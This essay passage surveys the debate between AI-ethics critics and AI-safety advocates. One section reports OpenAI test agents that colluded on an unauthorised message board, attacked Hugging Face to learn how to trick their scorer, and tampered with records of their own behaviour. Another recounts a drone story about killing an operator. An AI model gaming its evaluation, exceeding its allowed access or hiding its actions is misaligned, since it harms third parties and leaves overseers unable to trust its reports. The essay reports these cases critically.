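The reply to the pause letter also criticized the beliefs of the people who wrote the letter. Gebru and her colleagues said they were not surprised to see such a letter from "a longtermist organization", which they associated with a future of "radically enhanced posthumans", space colonies and trillions of digital people. Axbom (2023) quoted the passage on the day it appeared.

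Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later expanded this into a theory of why companies are trying to build AGI. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements hope to use technology to transcend human limits. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to clearer thinking, many of whose members worry about AI. In a 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres traced the whole group to the twentieth-century eugenics movement and argued that its discriminatory attitudes survive among people who speak of benefiting humanity.

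Their theory offers an explanation for why people who fear AGI are also building it. If someone believes that AGI will bring either utopia or extinction, building it first and building it safely can both look like duties. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres described the result as a race to the bottom to build ever larger language models.

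Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questioned whether the "TESCREAL" label is informative. It covers people with very different goals, from donors who buy bed nets to people who want to live forever. Crooked Timber's *From Algorithmic Monoculture to Epistemic Monoculture* (2023) describes a more concrete way of studying ideological influence. From spring 2022, researchers at Princeton tracked how AI safety was moving people, money, research and career advice towards what one of them called a "utopic vision of living with AI". Outsiders can check who funded a fellowship more easily than whether its founders inherited an attitude from eugenicists.

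Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the history, it does not settle whether the danger is real. Hinton, for one, spent his career in neural network research, not in longtermist circles. The most useful argument in their paper, which does not depend on the history, is that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can write an adequate safety test for a system that is supposed to do everything. They concluded that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and leave AGI alone. Many people in AI safety share the premise, and some share the conclusion.

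### Words without meaning

Bender's best-known argument comes from linguistics. She holds that meaning connects words to something outside language, such as an object or a speaker's intention. A language model learns from text alone, so in her view it can learn which words go together but not what they are about. She and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands. The octopus learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus cannot help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

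In *You Are Not a Parrot*, Elizabeth Weil's 2023 profile of her for *New York* magazine, Bender worried mainly about what will happen when people forget that a chatbot is not human. Many of Bender's readers also concluded that if a model only continues patterns of text, it has no goals, and talk of its resisting shutdown is confused.

A simplified version of this view spread well beyond linguistics. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, published in early 2026, found versions of it in *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow called AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". Transformer objected that predicting the next word across an enormous range of text may force a model to build some representation of the world the text describes. Besides training models on prediction, developers now reward answers that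 people prefer and train newer models to work through problems in steps.

The article compared the autocomplete view to a favourite point of climate sceptics, that carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but it does not show that the gas has little effect. The comparison is harsh, but it identifies the mistake. Bender claimed that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning "in principle", so no improvement in performance could refute her claim. Magazines turned this into a prediction about what AI would be able to do, and that prediction has done badly. In autumn 2025, *n+1* forecast that progress would stall, weeks before three much more capable models came out.

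The danger also does not depend on whether a machine understands anything in Bender's sense. If the octopus were tapping the cable to a missile base, most people would still worry, even if it did not know what a missile was.

Bender (2026) has since argued that "artificial intelligence" is not one thing. Separate, purpose-built systems handle protein folding, chess and translation, and calling them all AI creates the illusion of something that learns flexibly. This is a good reason not to treat a success in protein folding as a step towards a robot uprising. The argument is weaker for language models, because the same model can translate, write code and answer questions about law.

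### Yglesias's exchanges

Yglesias does not seem to have argued directly with any of these scholars. They made their arguments in parallel, to different audiences. The people known to have answered him, including the economists Robin Hanson and Brad DeLong, were not AI ethicists. Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI #15*, recorded several of Yglesias's social media posts from the first days of June 2023, when the statement on extinction was still news.

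In one exchange, Hanson, who leans libertarian, quoted a *Newsweek* article accusing large AI companies of seeking rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Yglesias then complained of a "question-begging discourse" about regulation, in which one group said that AI had special properties that exempted it from the standard libertarian objections, and the other group replied with those objections. Hanson answered that people like him always reason this way. They know the many ways regulation goes wrong, so they ask whether they dare make an exception. Like the industry's critics, Hanson was suspicious of self-serving regulation, but he came to that suspicion from the right. Bender and Gebru want more regulation, so Yglesias's complaint does not apply to them.

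Another post concerned a story in *Vice* about an AI-controlled drone. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, an American air force officer, had said that in a simulated test the drone scored points for destroying targets, so it killed the operator who kept telling it not to. Yglesias noted that this was the actual Skynet scenario and a serious failure to worry about. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, not a test anyone had run. The mechanism is still plausible, but the episode gives critics of doom talk a strong example of a frightening story that spread before anyone could check it.

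That week Marc Andreessen also published an essay dismissing the risk, four months before the manifesto that Yglesias answered at length. Yglesias noticed that the essay contained no argument against extinction risk. Paul Crowley, a programmer who shares the worry, told him this was "Bulverism", C. S. Lewis's name for explaining why an opponent holds a belief instead of showing that it is false, and Yglesias liked the word. The same charge fits the crudest versions of the marketing argument, though Yglesias does not seem to have used it against them. It would be unfair to Calo and Bender, who also gave reasons for thinking the danger far-fetched.

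In a later post in early 2025, Yglesias shared a screenshot of a column by Ezra Klein, and Kevin Roose of the *New York Times* reposted it with a complaint about the "social penalty for taking AGI progress seriously". Max Read, a left-leaning technology writer, wrote a longer answer, although mostly to people other than Yglesias. In *The A.I. backlash backlash*, Read conceded that models had become more reliable, and said that he used them to clean up transcripts and was often annoyed by smug dismissals of AI online.

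Read objected to the term "AGI" because, he wrote, it has no agreed test and people use it for everything from the apocalypse to a good new chatbot. A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI reportedly tied it to about $100 billion in profits. His deeper objection was that the term makes a gradual change, which people can influence as it happens, sound like a single deadline that they can only wait for. He was wrong to think that progress was slowing, but this objection does not depend on how fast AI advances. Yglesias's later essays on payroll taxes and lost jobs come close to answering it, since they treat AI as something for ordinary politics to manage.

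### The left divides

Bender and Hanna brought most of the critics' arguments together in *The AI Con* (2025). They called AI "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets" and predicted that it would make people's jobs much worse rather than take them. Their publisher's summary treats fears about AI as symptoms of the hype that companies also use to justify data theft and surveillance.

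Transformer argued that this position is incoherent because it has bosses replacing workers with something that cannot do the work. But employers sometimes replace a good service with a cheaper, worse one, and customers put up with it. The article's broader accusation is harder to dismiss. If the left treats AI as fake, it can only wait for the bubble to burst, and it gives up its say over how governments share the gains or limit the dangers. Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission, had called this a "generational mistake".

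The article acknowledged good reasons for distrust. Matt Bruenig, who founded the left-wing People's Policy Project and does not share the autocomplete view, pointed out that the technology industry had spent much of the previous decade promoting cryptocurrencies, which he considers useless for production. A historian who commented on the article said humanities scholars worry less about whether chatbots work than about what they are doing to education.

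Merchant replied that the left was winning the debate about AI. He and Transformer could both be right, because a movement can turn the public against an industry while misjudging what that industry's products will be able to do. Also on the left, *Current Affairs* supported AI safety legislation. Salon (2026) still insisted in June that AI is "just a tool", like rockets or medicines, and blamed it for surveillance, war crimes and the environmental damage from data centres. But it also called for a future in which people rather than AI bots make the decisions, which is close to what safety researchers mean by keeping control.

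Politicians have moved further than the magazines. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress on regulating AI, told Transformer that the constituents who came to him worried about what AI could do rather than doubting that it worked. Bernie Sanders has changed the most. In January 2025 Silver complained, in a passage Read quoted, that Sanders had mentioned AI only once on Twitter, and in passing. By 2026 he was writing in the *Guardian* that Congress discussed AI far too little, and he had hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI". One of his guests was Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute that published the pause letter.

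The podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026) mocks the panel as the latest stage in Bernie Sanders's "descent into doomerism". The guest, Nathalie Maréchal, has written about technology policy as a front line between fascism and democracy. The marketing argument is hard to apply to Sanders, because he has spent his career attacking large corporations and has no AI product to sell. Critics who want to apply it to him have to argue that the industry's story fooled him.

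## Where the two sides disagree and what the evidence shows

By August 2024, Yglesias thought people were wrong to divide the AI debate into doomers and optimists. Few of those who raise safety concerns say humanity is doomed, he wrote in *What the AI debate is really about*. Someone who wants the government to regulate power stations expects that an unregulated industry would kill people, and nobody calls that person an "electricity doomer". He also thought that most opponents of the safety camp were not optimists about AI. Some expected a bubble to burst, some hoped to get rich from start-ups, and others worried about algorithmic racism. But nearly all of these "superintelligence skeptics", as he called them, treated AI as the latest Silicon Valley product and had the same arguments about it that they had already had about crypto and social media.

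This puts Emily Bender and Marc Andreessen on the same side. Bristow and colleagues also trace much of the dispute to disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. But they find a difference in values too, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the odds. For example, Meredith Whittaker could accept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and still object that governments respond only when a danger reaches well-off people.

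### Belief in superintelligence

Yglesias's case for some effort at prevention requires only that the chance of uncontrollable AI is more than negligible and that people can do something useful about it. To argue that legislators should ignore the danger, a critic must be confident that one of these claims is false. Arguing only that present harms should come first requires much less certainty.

Yglesias was himself uncertain. According to O'Reilly's *Skepticism isn’t the same as doomerism* (2024), he warned that four years of rapid progress did not guarantee a fifth, and he thought ordinary regulation would matter a great deal if superintelligence never came.

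In February 2026 this uncertainty began to interfere with his work. He had planned an article arguing that AI would reduce the demand for lawyers and accountants, so more talented people would become teachers. A colleague asked whether the same change might make a traditional education less valuable. He wrote in Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer’s block* that almost any medium-run policy question now depended on how far AI would go, yet most people were still arguing about how useful the current models were.

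The economist Brad DeLong disagreed with the rest of the essay in *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession*. By his summary, Yglesias thought AI might level off as one more important invention, or might improve itself until it brought "total loss of explicit human control over the future of our planet". Yglesias did not know which would happen, and the two futures called for completely different policies. DeLong told him to remember the cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who had also been sure that everything was about to change. He expected AI to matter more than Bitcoin, but saw no evidence of rapid social upheaval. In his view, language models are "our tools, not our masters", a convenient way to search and recombine humanity's accumulated knowledge, which is the only superintelligence.

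DeLong supported this with a history of technological growth. By his rough estimates, technology improved by perhaps 1 percent per millennium before farming, 10 percent per century in the Middle Ages, and 2 percent per year since about 1875. Each recent generation has seen about a fifth of the economy transformed, and that now includes the work of people who write for a living. The history does show that societies survive upheaval, but it consists largely of accelerations, so it is an odd basis for ruling out another. DeLong's practical advice is better. Governments still have to run schools and pay pensions for the next ten years, and a columnist who stops writing about them because the world may change helps no one.

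### What the mathematics shows

Nine months later, the view of AI as a tool for searching old knowledge was much harder to defend. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checkers, and it passed.

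Nobody had written this proof down for a model to look up. If the model recombined existing mathematics, as a defender of DeLong could argue, it did what mathematicians also do. Expert forecasters had also underestimated the pace, giving a 10 percent chance that by the end of the year anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, a famous list that includes the Riemann hypothesis. The proof was part of a wave of similar results. djbinder (2026) concluded in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that the best systems had become superhuman at solving open problems.

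The safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He was alluding to a thought experiment in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which a machine asked to prove the hypothesis converts the solar system into computer hardware to help it think. The real system found a proof without seizing any resources. That is mildly reassuring, though Bostrom was describing a machine that would do anything to reach its goal, and nobody had claimed that every capable system would behave that way.

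Williams raised the less alarming possibility that the ability needed for such proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. A computer can immediately check whether a proof is right, so a model can practise on millions of examples. Running a company or a war gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for the hundreds of results that OpenAI had released in October, although he expected ideas from some of them to prove useful eventually. He still urged mathematicians in the same post to press AI companies on alignment and on preventing a catastrophe for civilisation.

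Computer security shows a similar gap between ability and damage. AI has helped people find software flaws much faster, but the number of flaws known to have been used in attacks was growing considerably more slowly, according to *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do.

The mathematics therefore refutes the claim that language models would never do anything original, but it provides almost no evidence about whether such a system would pursue goals its makers did not intend.

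### The attack on Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 bears more directly on that. OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking another company, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

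METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated. One of the three investigators was Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Yglesias had relied on in 2022. They read transcripts of the agents' reasoning, and Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some tried to tamper with records of their own behaviour. But the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, and most of their concealment was aimed at the scorer.

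This partly fits the argument that Yglesias took from the *Terminator* films. The agents broke into another company without being told to, because it seemed useful for their assigned task, as instrumental convergence predicts. But some of them deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others, so, unlike Skynet, they showed no general drive to survive.

Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blamed OpenAI. He compared the test to releasing experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one would avoid crashing for long enough to win a contest. He wrote that millions of programmers use similar agents with few problems, but that OpenAI had removed restrictions and contained its agents poorly. He expected more such incidents, which he described as "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk".

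Newport is right that the incident was not even a small catastrophe. It killed nobody, and the agents had no plan beyond a test score. But OpenAI's carelessness only gave the agents the opportunity; it doesn't explain why so many of them took it. Safety researchers have always assumed that companies in a hurry would be careless, and OpenAI, a leading company, failed for days to notice what hundreds of its own systems were doing.

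METR took no payment, which makes its findings more credible, but OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. The investigators spent six days on its premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and concentrated on events between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after July 13. The investigators did not examine the earlier message boards or the later intrusion, or assess how well the company's safeguards worked, so the public has only OpenAI's account of these.

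### Who profits from the warnings

The marketing argument returned that autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic and warned that humanity might not survive the next few years. Several Anthropic employees said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) replied that such talk "hasn't hurt business". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, made similar arguments.

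Yglesias had just conceded part of the point. Safety worriers believe that AI will transform the world and may then kill everyone, but an investor can act on the first belief and ignore the second. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that their financial advice had mostly been bullish. He had profited from advice to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and regretted ignoring advice to get a job at Anthropic. He found it "a little embarrassing" that their view was so hard to tell apart from optimism. A warning about AI can therefore raise a company's value, and Yglesias has had a modest stake in the boom himself.

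If the warnings were mainly salesmanship, companies would resist rules that held them to what they said, people with nothing to sell would have little reason to join in, and the warnings would bring the companies more benefit than trouble.

The lobbying record is some of the critics' best evidence. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but in August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, but Congress was not close to passing any. Anthropic criticised the first version of the bill but said, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. A theory about "the industry" doesn't account for this difference between the companies.

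Company statements have also changed with the political climate. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, observed that chief executives had recently stopped talking about superintelligence but had not changed their research much. If frightening talk reliably helped sales, they would have had no reason to stop. But going quiet while continuing similar research doesn't suggest much candour either.

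By summer 2026 some AI company leaders were speaking up again. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a statement whose signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research and that progress could outrun anyone's ability to control it. The signatories wanted society to have "the option to buy time", but said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* records that Altman called an employee petition on the pace of AI "very important" and said OpenAI had contributed to its wording. A company that helps to write its employees' warning wants some influence over what they ask for. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would be expensive for the leading companies, so they had more to lose by supporting these appeals than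 by endorsing the single-sentence statement of 2023.

The marketing argument is weakest when applied to people outside the companies, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Warnings bring them attention and sometimes research money, but they don't need investors to believe in a chatbot. Coxon gained fame but gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable start-ups. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defended Coxon against a smear campaign and considered him a credible witness to what people inside the two companies believe, even though Marcus thinks the fear of extinction by 2030 is absurd. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, came to a similar conclusion from his own sources. He suspected that OpenAI's plans to go public contributed to its recklessness, but thought sincere belief explained more of it.

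The warnings may also have begun to hurt the companies. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and it kept them off the market until July 1. Lawfare, which covers national security law, described the government's approach that October as a licensing system in practice. Officials had their own reasons, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings caused the order. But a company that keeps telling a government how dangerous its product is can hardly expect to choose the government's response. A critic could answer that licensing will hurt smaller rivals more in the long run, and that may be right. Even so, Anthropic lost its best products for nearly three weeks, which is a strange result if its warnings were meant as advertising.

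None of this would show whether the warnings are true. A roofer profits from telling a homeowner that the roof will leak, but the warning is sometimes correct. It makes sense to give little weight to a claim from someone who profits from it and to look for other evidence. If someone starts with a 1 percent estimate of disaster, and a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, hearing it should leave the estimate at 1 percent. If a critic of the company would be ten times more likely to give the warning when the danger was real than when it wasn't, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 9 percent. These figures are only an illustration, and 9 percent is too high if the people giving the warnings have all read the same books and talked to the same people. But in neither case does the speaker's profit lower the estimate below 1 percent.

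### Competition for attention and money

The distraction argument assumes both that attention is limited and that extinction risk and algorithmic bias draw on the same fixed supply of it. Time spent on extinction might come out of time for algorithmic bias, but it might equally come out of time for tax reform or football. Discussion of extinction might even lead people who would otherwise have ignored AI to read about bias. Those who reject the argument must believe that interest in one cause tends to increase interest in the other, or at least doesn't reduce it.

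Yglesias addressed an earlier version of this complaint in his 2022 Slow Boring essay on longtermism. He cited a chart by Tyler Maule of effective altruist funding, which showed that new money for catastrophic risks had added to money for global health rather than replacing it. He wrote that people who feared donors were neglecting the poor in favour of outlandish scenarios should "find some solace in that". The chart was a fair answer to them, but it has little bearing on AI ethics, which effective altruists had never funded much. Total funding was also growing quickly, partly thanks to Sam Bankman-Fried, which made it easier for donors to avoid hard choices between causes.

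The grants that AI ethics groups received are more relevant. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave $570,000 over five years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. In August 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, it gave the group another $1.33 million over three years. Ford's support for Timnit Gebru's institute went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they did not say by when. Foundations plan grants many months ahead, so these figures are stronger evidence against a sudden collapse in funding than against a slow decline. They also can't show how much the groups would have received without the talk of extinction.

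Public interest did not obviously shift away from the critics either. Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster during or just after the alarm of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model of Google searches from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and a fall of about the same size in searches about copyright. These effects are fairly small, and most of the others could not be distinguished from zero. The model also assumes that no hidden cause, such as a big news story, moved several of these searches at once, which is hard to believe of 2023.

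Environmental politics offers a loose precedent. Air pollution already kills millions of people a year, while the worst effects of climate change lie in the future, yet rich countries kept reducing air pollution after they began to worry about the climate. They might have reduced it faster without that worry.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument by experiment in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people online, mostly in the United States and partly in Britain, for three studies between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat, about its immediate harms, or about its benefits, or to a control group that read nothing. All participants then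 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

In every group, people thought immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses were more likely than existential ones. Reading about extinction raised their rating of AI's ability to cause it by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second study, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which hints at distraction. However, that result just missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the large number of hypotheses, and the larger third study found no such effect.

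Some readers overstated the study's findings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treated the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Her participants read a few headlines and answered questions straight away, which is very different from following years of news coverage. Survey respondents can also worry about every risk at once, while a legislator with time for only one hearing has to choose between them.

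The public may never have been very distractible on this subject. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about extinction had not led to lasting public activism, and that people became more concerned when they heard about jobs, relationships and mental health. But the critics always worried mainly about officials and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people see minds in machines, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation.

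Governments' actions in 2023 offer support to both sides. President Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. But at the international summit Britain held that November, three of the four discussions of risk concerned dangers related to existential risk, and only one dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present harms. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This is the clearest example of the trade-off critics had predicted, although the government was also adjusting to a new American administration that disliked work on bias for reasons unrelated to extinction.
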